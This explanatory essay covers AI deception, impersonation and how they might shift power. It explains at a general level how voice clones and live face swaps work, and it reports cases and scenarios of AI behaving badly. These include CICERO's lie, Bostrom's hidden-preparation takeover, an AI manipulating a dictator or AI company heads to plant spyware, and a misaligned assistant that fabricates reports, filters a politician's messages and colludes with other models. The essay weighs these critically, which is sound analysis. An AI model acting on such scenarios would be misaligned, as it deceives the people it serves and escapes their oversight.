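# AI Deception and Impersonation and the Distribution of Power

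## What deception, impersonation and power mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can argue a case, hold a conversation under an invented name, copy a particular person's voice and put that person's face on somebody else during a live video call. Criminals have used these abilities to steal money. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with fake versions of colleagues. A larger worry is that AI might shift power from some people to others, or to the AI systems themselves. People obey officials, lend money, vote and fight partly because of what they believe, and AI makes false beliefs easy to produce.

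It might also shift very little. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review research on persuasion by language models, the programs behind chatbots. They point out that advertisers, campaigners and governments have long refined persuasion, that models may add little to the best human messages, and that efforts on opposite sides of a question may cancel out.

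### Deception, persuasion, manipulation and impersonation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the content is true or false. For example, a doctor might persuade a patient to take a drug by explaining the trial results. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has run out of reasons why Tonya should do what he wants, so he makes her feel guilty for preferring something else.

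Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's goal. It does not need a lie, or even words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* repeats Kant's example of packing a bag as though for a holiday to catch a thief. True statements can also deceive, as when an academic books a table as "Dr." so that the restaurant takes him for a physician.

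Impersonation means passing as a particular real person, as the holder of an office, or, for a machine, as a human being. For example, someone who isn't a police officer might wear a police uniform. The false belief is about who the speaker is, and everything else the speaker says may be accurate. A fraudster posing as a bank's security department can read out the customer's real address and last three payments. Because these details are accurate, they make the call more convincing, and checking them will not expose the fraudster.

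Researchers define these terms differently. Jones and Bergen treat deception as a type of manipulation and manipulation as a type of persuasion, and they define manipulation as covert. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging and guilt trips hide nothing, and most people would still call them manipulative. The wider definition above includes these cases. Experiments can rarely separate the categories, because a person or model told to change someone's mind will usually mix sound arguments with tricks.

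### Whether a machine can deceive

On the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief and knows or believes that it is false. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him, because she didn't intend to cause his false belief. Nobody has settled whether a language model has beliefs or intentions, so this definition can't settle whether one has deceived anyone.

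In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues drop the requirement of intent. They say a system deceives when it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. One of their cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. CICERO went offline for ten minutes during a game, and when a human player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A player who believes this trusts CICERO as a fellow human, and that trust helps CICERO win. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), doesn't require intent either. Its test is whether a signal leads the receiver to a false belief and then to an action that benefits the AI system.

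The girlfriend message also illustrates the critics' objection. People often write such things in online chats, and a model that has learned from those chats may produce the sentence because it is a likely reply, not because it helps the model win. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on insider information and the other to decide whether it will admit this. In a quarter of runs the machine trades and conceals, and an observer who looks only at those runs will conclude that it is lying, even though it does not select concealment for any advantage it brings.

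The coin example is a stronger objection to counting incriminating transcripts than to Park and colleagues' definition, which already requires a systematic link between the falsehood and some outcome. Shkolnikov accepts their definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model said what it said. To explain that, he proposes comparing two falsehoods: a model that has traded can deny it, which protects the gain, and a model that has not traded can falsely confess, which gains nothing. If the model tends to choose the falsehood only when it brings a benefit, then the advantage of misleading someone is part of what causes the choice. Even this would not show that the model formed the aim itself, since the prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

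Other critics worry about over-interpretation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Excited researchers read sentences into the signs of a chimpanzee called Nim until one of them, Herb Terrace, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by contrast, argues that it is hard to stop talking about belief, because an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. It adds that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals.

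Ward and colleagues, whose account *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises, take a middle position that is probably the most useful one. They say an agent causes an outcome intentionally if it would have been just as content to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. In CICERO's case, the test is whether a truthful answer about the outage would have served equally well if the human player were going to trust it whatever it wrote. If so, CICERO lied to win that trust. An experimenter can approximate this test by changing the incentives and watching whether the falsehoods change with them. Jones and Bergen call falsehoods that do "strategic deception".

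The dispute over definitions hardly matters for questions of power when a fraudster tells a model what to say. The deceptive aim is the fraudster's, as Shkolnikov observes, and the victim loses the same amount under any definition, so a behavioural one is enough. But the claim that AI systems deceive on their own account needs more than a behavioural definition, because only a system whose falsehoods depend on what it gains from them can be expected to deceive again in a new situation where it would gain from deceiving.

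Manipulation raises the same puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever sells more goods or wins more votes for a candidate. The algorithm may well settle on tricks that no designer chose. The philosopher Michael Klenk answers that someone can manipulate people without planning to mislead them, by being careless about whether the influence gives them any good reason to act.

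### Power, and the beliefs under it

Power is the ability to get others to act, or to decide outcomes that bind them, through authority, money, force or consent. This definition draws on two older ones, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes. The sociologist Max Weber described power as people's chance of realising their will even against resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. Dahl's definition suggests measuring power as the difference between what B does with and without A's intervention.

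By that measure, a caller who talks a clerk into wiring money has power over the clerk for the length of the call. Dominance, by contrast, is a lasting advantage in power that rivals cannot undo by ordinary means such as an election, a lawsuit or a better product. Even many successful deceptions may not make anyone dominant.

David Hume made the classic case that power depends on belief. He wrote in the 1740s that because the governed always outnumber their governors, rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", in military despotisms as well as free states (Hume, *Of the First Principles of Government*). A Roman emperor could force unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion of him. Hume also reasons in *Of the Original Contract* that people are so nearly equal in bodily strength that only their own consent could first have put them under anyone's authority.

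Each of the four sources of power has a point at which a false belief can get in:

- **Authority.** An order works when the person who receives it believes that it comes from someone entitled to give it. The police uniform exploits this, and so does a cloned voice of the chief executive.
- **Money.** A bank pays out when it believes that the account holder has asked. Prices rest on belief as well. Bateman (2020), in *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams*, imagines a fake video in which a chief executive makes damaging remarks. The criminals bet on a fall in the share price and collect even if the company disproves the video within hours.
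- **Force.** Soldiers act on orders that they take to be genuine, from commanders whom they take to be legitimate. The economist Kenneth Boulding, in the summary by Irenees, a website on peace-building, held that military institutions rest mainly on threats but also need respect and legitimacy.
- **Consent.** Voters and citizens go by what they think is true and by what they think others think. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, cite the divine right of kings, an idea that strengthened the very people who promoted it. They also cite governments that pay people to post praise online, since a view that looks popular attracts followers.

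Power depends only partly on what people believe. A missile destroys its target regardless, and a company that requires two signatures and a call back to a known number does not pay out on the basis of a voice alone. Institutions have always had to deal with impostors, and much of their procedure exists for that reason.

### How a machine passes for a person

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Developers first train a model on recordings of many speakers, and it learns to separate the words of an utterance from the qualities of the voice. The impersonator then supplies a sample of the target's speech, perhaps from a voicemail greeting or an interview. The sample needs to be a few seconds or a few minutes long, depending on the system. The software turns it into a set of numbers that describe pitch, timbre and accent. The impersonator then types or speaks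 a text, and the model generates the same words in the target's voice, even if the target has never said them. For a live call, the software converts the impersonator's speech in short slices and sends each one after a brief delay.

A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. The live face swap matters most for impersonation. In each frame from the operator's webcam, the software finds the face and marks the position of the eyes, nose and mouth. A neural network then generates a new face with the target's features and the operator's expression, head angle and lighting. The software blends this face into the original frame and passes the result to the video-call program as if it came from an ordinary camera. It must do all this many times a second. Older systems needed many pictures of the target and a long training run for each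 new face, while newer ones can work from a single photograph.

To make a language model play a persona, an operator writes an instruction describing who the model is supposed to be, what that person knows, how they write and what the conversation should achieve. The operator may also add some of the target's real emails. The model processes the instruction and the conversation so far, scores every possible next piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It has no settled character behind its replies. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which a user asks a model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", then later asks which number it chose. The model answers 7, but this does not prove that it had chosen any number before the user asked. A persona's biography works the same way. The model can invent a childhood or a sick aunt when someone asks, which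 lets it improvise quickly, but it may contradict itself later unless the operator stores its earlier replies.

Such a model can hold a phone conversation without a human operator when it is connected to speech recognition for input and a voice clone for output.

### What AI changes for the deceiver

None of the tricks is new. AI changes how much each contact costs, how many contacts are possible, how closely the imitation resembles the person copied, and whether it can reply in real time. Earlier methods forced a choice between reaching many people and responding to each one. Bulk email was cheap and reached millions but could not respond to a suspicious question. A telephone swindler could respond but had to spend an hour on each victim, and gifted mimics were rare.

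Cheaper contacts let a scheme profit from a lower success rate. If a contact costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *v* when it succeeds, then *n* contacts yield an expected profit of *n*(*pv* − *c*), which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*v*. In an invented example where each success brings in $1,000, a human caller who costs $5 per call must fool one person in 200 to break even, while automated calls at five cents each need to succeed only once in 20,000. Likeness and real-time answers raise *p*, and a convincing copy of a finance director may raise *v* as well. But *p* can also fall, because people who hear many fake voices may stop trusting voices.

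Cheaper deception affects politics through influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. Jones and Bergen cite speculation by Goldstein and colleagues that lower costs will expand existing operations and bring in new actors, including firms that sell propaganda as a service.

### Who might gain

Those who are already powerful have advantages. Burtell and Woodside list money, personal data and AI expertise among the factors that will determine who can persuade with AI, and governments and large companies have plenty of all three. Their lead would grow under exclusive access, when only a few people can use the most capable systems. Prominent people are also well placed to gain the liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

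The low price helps newcomers. By 2019 criminals had already used a clone of a chief executive's voice to take $243,000 from a British energy company, according to Bateman. Burtell and Woodside warn that a ban on commercial use of persuasive AI might also unintentionally give the advantage to states and criminals.

The companies that supply the models are easy to overlook because they can profit without deceiving anyone. They charge the fraudster and the fraudster's bank for the same service. They also decide what their models will refuse to do and which views the models favour. Jones and Bergen suggest that suppliers of advertising-funded assistants might sell this control to the highest bidder. Burtell and Woodside imagine a chatbot companion that recommends a restaurant that paid for the mention and later, after a televised debate, casts doubt on one of the candidates.

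The remaining candidates are AI systems acting for themselves, which Park and colleagues fear could use deception to increase their own power. This claim needs the most evidence, because it requires both that the system deceives in pursuit of its own objectives and that it can keep what it gains (money, computer access or people willing to act for it) after the humans in charge notice.

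## Arguments that skill at deceiving leads to dominance

Deceiving one clerk wins a fraudster one payment. Dominance takes much more, and people who think that AI deception could produce it rely on a chain of claims that they rarely set out in full. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Power rests on other people's beliefs.
2. Whoever can shape those beliefs can direct what people do.
3. AI systems will come to shape beliefs better than people can.
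4. Defenders will not keep up.
5. The advantage compounds, so an early lead becomes a lasting one.

The conclusion is that the most persuasive AI systems, or the people who control them, will dominate everyone else. The argument depends on all five premises. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The more modest conclusion that AI deception will shift some power to someone requires much less to be true. Most authors who defend these premises write about persuasion in general, which may be honest. Deception becomes relevant when the persuader wants something that the audience would refuse if it knew the truth.

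The best-known version of this argument is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help such a system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, social manipulation would help the system escape human control, win support and steer people towards what it wants. In the summary's takeover scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself and in time does most of that work. The system then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally acts openly, perhaps killing people to remove opposition.

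Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could out-manipulate every government, company and rival AI put together would dominate almost by definition, at least in matters that manipulation can decide, so the real dispute is whether any system will become that skilled. In Bostrom's scenario, deception gives the system time and access during the secret stage, but the decisive lead comes from self-improvement. Later authors have argued that much less skill would be enough to dominate.

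### Belief, money and force

Hume observed that even a despot must lead his guards by their opinion of him, which supports the claim that power rests on belief. An obvious objection is that belief is not enough, because guards also need weapons and wages, and somebody has to keep the power stations running. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an AI safety forum, asks what a system would do with power if it could persuade anyone but could not run a civilisation without people. Another commenter replies that it would convince everyone that researchers had made AI safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could run a civilisation, and then take over. That may be right, but in this scenario the system could take over only once it had the robots.

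The essay argues that controlling a dictator would be enough for an AI to become dominant. Twentieth-century dictators were constrained by other people, but they could still order their subjects to build what their armies needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. An AI that controlled such a ruler could have him order the building of the infrastructure it needs to stop depending on humans.

AI could also make the premise less true. A ruler with automated weapons and police, as in the AI-enabled coups that some researchers fear, would no longer need the guards' good opinion. Skill at deceiving people would then matter less, because the ruler would depend on fewer people.

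In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues argue that AI systems could gain economic power first and then use deception to protect it. They start from OpenAI's stated mission of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If that succeeds, AI systems might in practice decide how most resources are used. Wealthy people and companies have long protected their position by giving politicians selected information, paying for misleading research and media reports, and manipulating the legal system. AI systems could do the same with the resources they manage, and the humans nominally in charge might become "mere figureheads".

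In this version, AI systems would need to be only competent lobbyists, not brilliant persuaders, because they would already have the money. But it assumes that AI systems first gain control over most resources and then use them for aims their owners don't share. The first assumption is a forecast about the economy and the second is a forecast about AI motives, and experiments on persuasion can't test either.

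Park and colleagues add that deception helps with both soft power, which works through appeal and prestige, and hard power, which works through threats and violence. Their examples of soft power include AI companions and AI-led religions. For hard power, they mention the decoys and model tanks that Iraq used in the first Gulf War. Iraq lost that war, so the example also shows that deception can do little for the weaker army.

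Organisations can test the first premise on a small scale by sending their staff fake orders and counting how many the staff carry out. Extending the result to a whole state is speculation, since a state has many more people who might check an order or refuse it.

### Whose beliefs would have to change

A persuader has far fewer minds to change when a decision rests with a president rather than a majority of voters. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review, cites Sotala's (2018) argument that manipulating a few people could be catastrophic if they hold positions of power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise predicts that a superhuman persuader would have the most influence where power is heavily concentrated. If these arguments are right, the second premise depends on institutions as much as on persuasive skill, since a president who needs a legislature's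 consent is a less valuable target than one who doesn't.

People also don't always act on what they claim to believe. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes separates beliefs that strongly guide someone's actions from those that mainly signal group membership. The second kind is probably easier to change, but changing it achieves less. She adds that the more people profess a belief for show, the more likely it is that some will take it seriously and act on it.

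*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how an AI might go from influence to rule by choosing a human proxy and helping that person take over a country. More realistically, the AI would back several proxies and concentrate its help on those who make progress. The author doesn't expect a takeover to happen this way, because an AI would probably have faster routes, but presents the scenario as a lower bound on what an AI could do. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took power with human abilities, so an AI with slightly better ones should be able to help someone else do the same.

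The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend who believed that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders notice an easy profit and compete it away. The friend thought that easy routes to power disappear similarly, because people notice strange events, adapt to new tricks and push back. Software doesn't do this, which is why a hacker can suddenly take over a computer.

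The author replies that this market has failed before, when very able politicians met a crisis. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. The AI might also help to destabilise a society, and much of Leninism is advice on how to do this. Or AI might cause the crisis without anyone planning it, for example through mass unemployment.

A sceptic can still say that the dictators were lucky. The essay answers that they were unusually open about wanting power, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. It argues that scheming ambition must have helped dictators because it is common among them and rare in general. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even if nearly every dictator was an ambitious schemer, nearly all ambitious schemers may have failed. The essay concedes that most do fail, but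 it has no count of the failures, so it can't show how often schemers succeed.

The portfolio is supposed to make up for those failures. Backing 100 proxies, each with an independent 1% chance of taking power, would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But the chances would not be independent, because the exposure of one proxy would warn police and journalists about the others, and proxies in the same country would compete for the same office. The friend's reactive society would defend itself this way, and the essay says little about it.

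Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who reviewed Bostrom's book, doubts the more basic claim that intelligence leads to power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous physical power. Davis replies, as *Superintelligence 8* quotes him, that a much larger increase came before humans and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule them.

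### Whether AI will persuade better than people

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that he expects AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something that isn't in the child's interest. The adult knows more, reasons better, has more psychological tricks and may be willing to ignore ethics. The analogy makes such a gap between AI and people easier to imagine, but it isn't evidence that the gap will exist. Adults can also consult other adults, or another AI, before agreeing to anything.

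*Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 Center on Long-Term Risk essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a more concrete reason to expect AI systems to improve at persuasion. Kokotajlo argues that many persuasion strategies work only after somebody has refined them on a large number of similar people, which is more practice than any human persuader gets. An AI system trained on millions of conversations could get that practice. In his invented example, the system learns that people of a certain type become flustered when someone challenges their prejudice against machine consciousness. If it then responds sympathetically and changes the subject, half of them accept an argument for machine rights a week later, compared with 10% otherwise.

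Barnes estimates that $100 million could buy a developer about 30 million ten-minute practice conversations, with people paid $20 an hour to talk to a system and report their opinions afterwards. She also expects persuasion to be easier to learn than long-term strategy, because the result of a conversation is available within minutes or days. But the opinions people report right after a conversation may differ from what they believe a month later, and a system trained on those reports might learn to win polite agreement rather than lasting belief.

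Developers have commercial reasons to try. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. Barnes puts propaganda spending at tens of billions but says she has seen no reliable estimate.

Barnes also gives an evolutionary counterargument. People who could manipulate others and avoid manipulation probably had an advantage in the ancestral environment, so evolution should have left few easy tricks that work on a wary adult in a short conversation. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reasons that evolution optimised the human mind much more for persuasion than for mathematics, and so expects superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter has doubts, though, because language models already seem fairly persuasive.

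The argument gives a reason to expect AI to become persuasive late, but it doesn't establish a limit on how persuasive AI can become. Evolution also shaped human running, and cars are still faster than people. As Barnes says, the argument also covers only brief contact with untrusted strangers.

Past attempts at persuasion give sceptics better support. Barnes notes that political canvassing in the US appears to have very small effects, and that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. The measurable effects of propaganda she found were mostly around one or two percentage points of vote share. MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, achieved little. But most of the interventions in those studies were also tiny, such as a few minutes of television a week. Personal attention has always been scarce, and AI could supply it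 without limit. Barnes thinks AI's influence may be better compared to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

Some sceptics think that persuasion leaves little room for skill. It might be closer to noughts and crosses, where nobody can be much better than a careful beginner, than to chess, where the best players beat nearly everyone. Its results are noisy, listeners resist, and salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and trying often. Politicians who look like geniuses may just have suited their times, since few of them rose to power repeatedly in different systems.

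The reply is that AI persuasion could have a large effect even if there is a low limit on how persuasive an AI can be. An AI as good as the best human persuaders could talk to everyone separately, using what it knows about each person. Kokotajlo argues that a coach whose advice makes a request 30% more likely to succeed would already be "a big deal". This seems right for elections and sales, where small changes add up, but an increase of that size wouldn't help much with a general who has to be certain before he joins a coup.

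*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* offers "AI psychosis" as evidence that existing systems can already strongly influence people. In these cases, users become deluded during long exchanges with a chatbot, and some wreck their lives. The author grants that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. A further problem is that a system that wants power must move a chosen person towards a chosen action, whereas these cases involve whoever happened to be vulnerable and whatever delusion happened to develop.

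This premise is the easiest to test, and Barnes suggests definitions that would make a test possible. For "highly competent persuasion", the experimenter warns people that an AI avatar may lie to them and lets them talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them then trust it more than their other sources for the next few days. Weaker versions are a companion that comes to influence someone as much as a partner would, and an assistant so reliable on matters people can check that they also follow it on matters they can't. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance for each weaker version. She was writing when GPT-3 was OpenAI's main language model, and she called the numbers "very made-up".

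*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that GPT-4 already matched or beat human persuaders in some evaluations. Matching people in a short written exchange still falls well short of winning the trust of someone who has been told to expect lies.

### Vigilance, and trust that an AI has earned

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. They compare a message with what they already believe, and they judge whether the source is competent and whether it has a reason to mislead them. Mass persuasion therefore mostly fails, and when it seems to work, the audience was usually ready to accept the message. If Mercier is right, better wording won't much help an AI persuade people who distrust it.

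But vigilance about sources also means trusting the ones that have been right before. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum essay, bases its case on this. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The author thinks it will be in people's interest, for most purposes, to believe what such a system tells them, so it is a mistake to imagine it as a salesman.

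The essay's main example is a busy politician whose AI tries to turn him against a longtime adviser. The AI has a good record. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now it tells him that the adviser is secretly undermining him. Over the next month, his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank report, which the AI fabricated, says the adviser's foreign policy advice has been consistently bad. Angry emails arrive from constituents, some real and some synthetic, about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest arguments it can find.

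The politician's mistake is to count these as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose he starts out 1% sure that the adviser is disloyal, then sees six reports, each three times as likely to appear if the adviser is disloyal as if he isn't. If the reports are independent, he should become about 88% sure. If all six repeat one claim by the same AI, they are worth no more than a single report, and he should be only about 3% sure. He may not be able to tell from the reports whether they are independent.

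The author assumes close to the worst case, in which the AI is trying hard to convince people of specific falsehoods and different models work together. In that case, the author claims, an AI could persuade most people of something slightly outside the range of normal opinion, such as an adviser's betrayal, but probably not that 1 + 1 = 3.

One objection is that governments adopt technology slowly, so the AI will never get close enough to the politician. But adoption is already under way, according to the essay, which cites US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. Another objection is that people resist giving up beliefs when doing so would hurt them. An AI can often avoid this resistance by presenting a request as good for the politician's constituents and his re-election. Both replies are reasonable,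 though a politician would need to trust an assistant far more to dismiss a colleague on its word than to have it summarise a bill.

The objection that others will expose the lie is harder to answer. The adviser has every reason to defend himself, and a competing AI might contradict the first one. The author points out that the AI may filter the politician's messages, that people often keep false beliefs despite attempts to correct them, and that two AIs might collude or a rival might never see the relevant claim. An open argument between AIs could still confuse the politician, or he might dismiss it as one of the mistakes these systems sometimes make. *AI Deception* cites an experiment by Banovic and colleagues (2023) that supports this worry. Chess players sometimes deferred to a confident but untrustworthy AI adviser even though they also had advice from a trustworthy one.

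Still, the adviser's position is better than the essay suggests. He can produce his diary, his colleagues can say where he was, and the think tank can deny that it wrote the report. The AI must prevent every one of these checks or explain away the results, and one clear failure would damage the track record that made it persuasive. A single lie just before an irreversible decision is therefore more dangerous than a long campaign of lies.

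Distrusting every AI is a possible defence, but it has significant drawbacks. The essay predicts that officials who distrust capable systems will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that people who have learned to resist AI persuasion may also reject true and important ideas. A society that protected itself from manipulation this way could still make worse decisions.

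Kokotajlo notes that defences against persuasion have improved along with persuasion tools, and that nobody knows which side has gained. He thinks the balance may tip towards the tools, mainly because they improve with AI and with the analysis of very large data sets, both of which are advancing rapidly. Another of his reasons is that the tools can learn constantly from a whole population, while past propagandists had slow and unreliable feedback. He expects a gradual shift of limited size. He doubts that persuasion tools will improve massively or suddenly, but he hasn't ruled it out.

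Experimenters could test parts of this premise by giving officials an AI assistant that gives accurate advice for weeks, then inserting one false accusation and recording which officials check it. Whether future AIs would collude across a government is much harder to test, because it depends on what goals those systems turn out to have.

### Whether an early lead would last

Kokotajlo describes how an advantage might grow among ideologies, and his account doesn't require an AI with aims of its own. Believers would use persuasion tools on outsiders to convert them and on themselves to stay faithful. The balance between ideologies might not change if all had equally good tools, but he expects access to be unequal. Larger ideologies have more money and data for building tools, and the tools improve with use. The likely result is fewer and more powerful ideologies, with less internal disagreement.

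Small advantages can matter a great deal. One of his examples is a tool that helps an idea spread 10% faster. After 25 rounds of sharing, that idea would have grown about eleven times as much as an otherwise equal rival (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8). The calculation assumes that the rival never copies the tool, nobody tires of the message and there are always new people to convert, but none of these conditions holds for long in ordinary politics or advertising.

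Barnes explains why a lead might become permanent. Ideologies pass on imperfectly, and children often drift from their parents' beliefs. Highly persuasive AI could make transmission much more faithful. People would also have a reason to keep themselves and their children away from other groups' material, for fear that a hostile AI would manipulate them. She thinks this could lead, in an extreme case, to stable authoritarianism or to isolated groups that can hardly cooperate. Isolation would be bad, but it wouldn't be dominance, because a group that listens only to its own AI can't be persuaded by anyone else's.

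An AI with its own aims may compound an advantage fastest by persuading people who can make it more capable. One commenter on the chapter summary *Superintelligence 8: Cognitive superpowers* suggests that a system with superhuman skill at social manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes the heads of AI companies as the first targets. The author argues that they already expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards things they helped to create. A company under the AI's influence could slip spyware into the code its models write for customers and reach almost a billion people through its chat service.

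In this scenario, someone would have to win over the chief executive, and engineers, security staff, customers and rival companies would all have to miss the spyware or keep quiet about it. The leverage is still real, because so many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, and gaining it doesn't require persuading a whole country.

Another commenter on the essay argues the opposite, that if AI makes everyone persuasive, more people will compete for influence and power may become more evenly spread. Someone replies in the same thread that the machinery is extremely expensive, and its owners could use what it produces to keep power for themselves. The two commenters disagree mainly about who will have access, which an experiment measuring how well one AI persuades one person cannot settle.

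Barnes and Kokotajlo have estimated these risks, and both put them well below what the argument concludes. Barnes thought the risk from persuasion, considered separately from misaligned AI in general, was perhaps ten times smaller than the risk from more standard scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion is a more important problem than aligning AI with human aims. He thinks even a small decline in how well a society reasons is worth worrying about, because it will also make the society slower to notice and solve its other problems with AI.

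## Models of who gains when persuasion becomes cheap

Whether persuasive AI spreads power or concentrates it depends partly on who can use it and what it costs, and a formal model has to specify both. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. As AI lowers the price, the elite gains more control over what the public thinks, and Kunievsky works out how it would use that control.

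### Buying a majority

In each period, the elite wants one of two policies, 0 or 1, depending on circumstances. It wants policy 1 with probability π and policy 0 otherwise, regardless of what it wanted before. The share of the public that supports policy 1 is *p*. The elite can carry out policy 1 if *p* is above one half and policy 0 if *p* is below one half. At exactly one half it can carry out either, because it would only need to win over a handful of people.

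The elite gains *H* whenever it gets the policy it wants. Changing support by *x* in either direction costs *c*(*x*). The cost is convex, so each further step costs more than the last. Kunievsky assumes this because a small group is much easier to convince than a whole society. The cost can cover schooling, subsidies and coercion as well as true or false messages. Deception matters in this model only if it changes more people's support for the same money.

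In the last period, the elite has no future to plan for, so it spends nothing if the majority already agrees with it. Otherwise, the most it would do is move support to exactly one half, since going further would cost more and gain nothing. Let Δ be the distance at which the move costs as much as the policy is worth to the elite, so that *c*(Δ) = *H*. An elite that wants policy 1 spends nothing if support for that policy is below 1/2 − Δ, and an elite that wants policy 0 spends nothing if support for policy 1 is above 1/2 + Δ.

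For example, suppose that *H* = 1 and *c*(*x*) = *kx*², so a lower *k* means cheaper persuasion. Suppose also that the elite wants policy 1 but only 25% of the public supports it.

| *k* | Δ | Lowest support worth raising to 50% | Cost of going from 25% to 50% | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 30% | 1.56 | Gives up |
| 16 | 0.25 | 25% | 1.00 | Is indifferent |
| 6.25 | 0.4 | 10% | 0.39 | Buys the majority and keeps 0.61 |

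A fall in *k* from 25 to 17 would change nothing here, but a slightly larger fall would change the whole country's policy. Steady progress in persuasion could therefore have little visible effect on politics for some time, then a large one.

### Why a single elite would divide the public

An elite that expects to stay in power also has to consider what it might want later. If *k* is again 6.25 and the elite wants policy 0, which 75% of the public supports, it doesn't need to persuade anyone today. But it has a 50% chance of wanting policy 1 tomorrow, and persuasion would then cost it 0.39, so the expected cost of waiting is about 0.20.

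The elite can lower its expected cost by starting now. Raising support for policy 1 from 25% to a third costs 0.04 today and reduces the cost it may face tomorrow to 0.17. The expected total is about 0.13, counting future costs the same as present ones. The elite therefore pays to shrink a majority that agrees with it, because it may later want a majority for policy 1.

Kunievsky proves that this holds generally for a single elite, over two periods or infinitely many. If the elite moves opinion at all, it moves it towards an even split. Once opinion is evenly split, the elite leaves it there and gets whatever policy it wants at no further cost. Cheaper persuasion makes each step at least as large. In Kunievsky's simulations, the pull towards an even split is also stronger when the elite is more patient or has more at stake.

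In this model, "polarisation" means only that the public is evenly divided on one question. The two halves need not dislike each other, and a public can be evenly divided for many reasons unrelated to an elite.

The result also depends on the cost being convex, meaning that each additional percentage point of public opinion costs more to shift than the last. If every point cost the same, an elite that already had its majority would wait, because it might never need to shift opinion. AI may bring costs closer to that case, since the millionth conversation costs no more to run than the first, but the last people to be convinced are probably the most stubborn, which would keep costs rising.

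### Why two elites might do the opposite

An even split in public opinion is less attractive to an elite if its rival governs next. In the second version of Kunievsky's model, two elites alternate in power and always want opposite policies, and only the one in power can move opinion.

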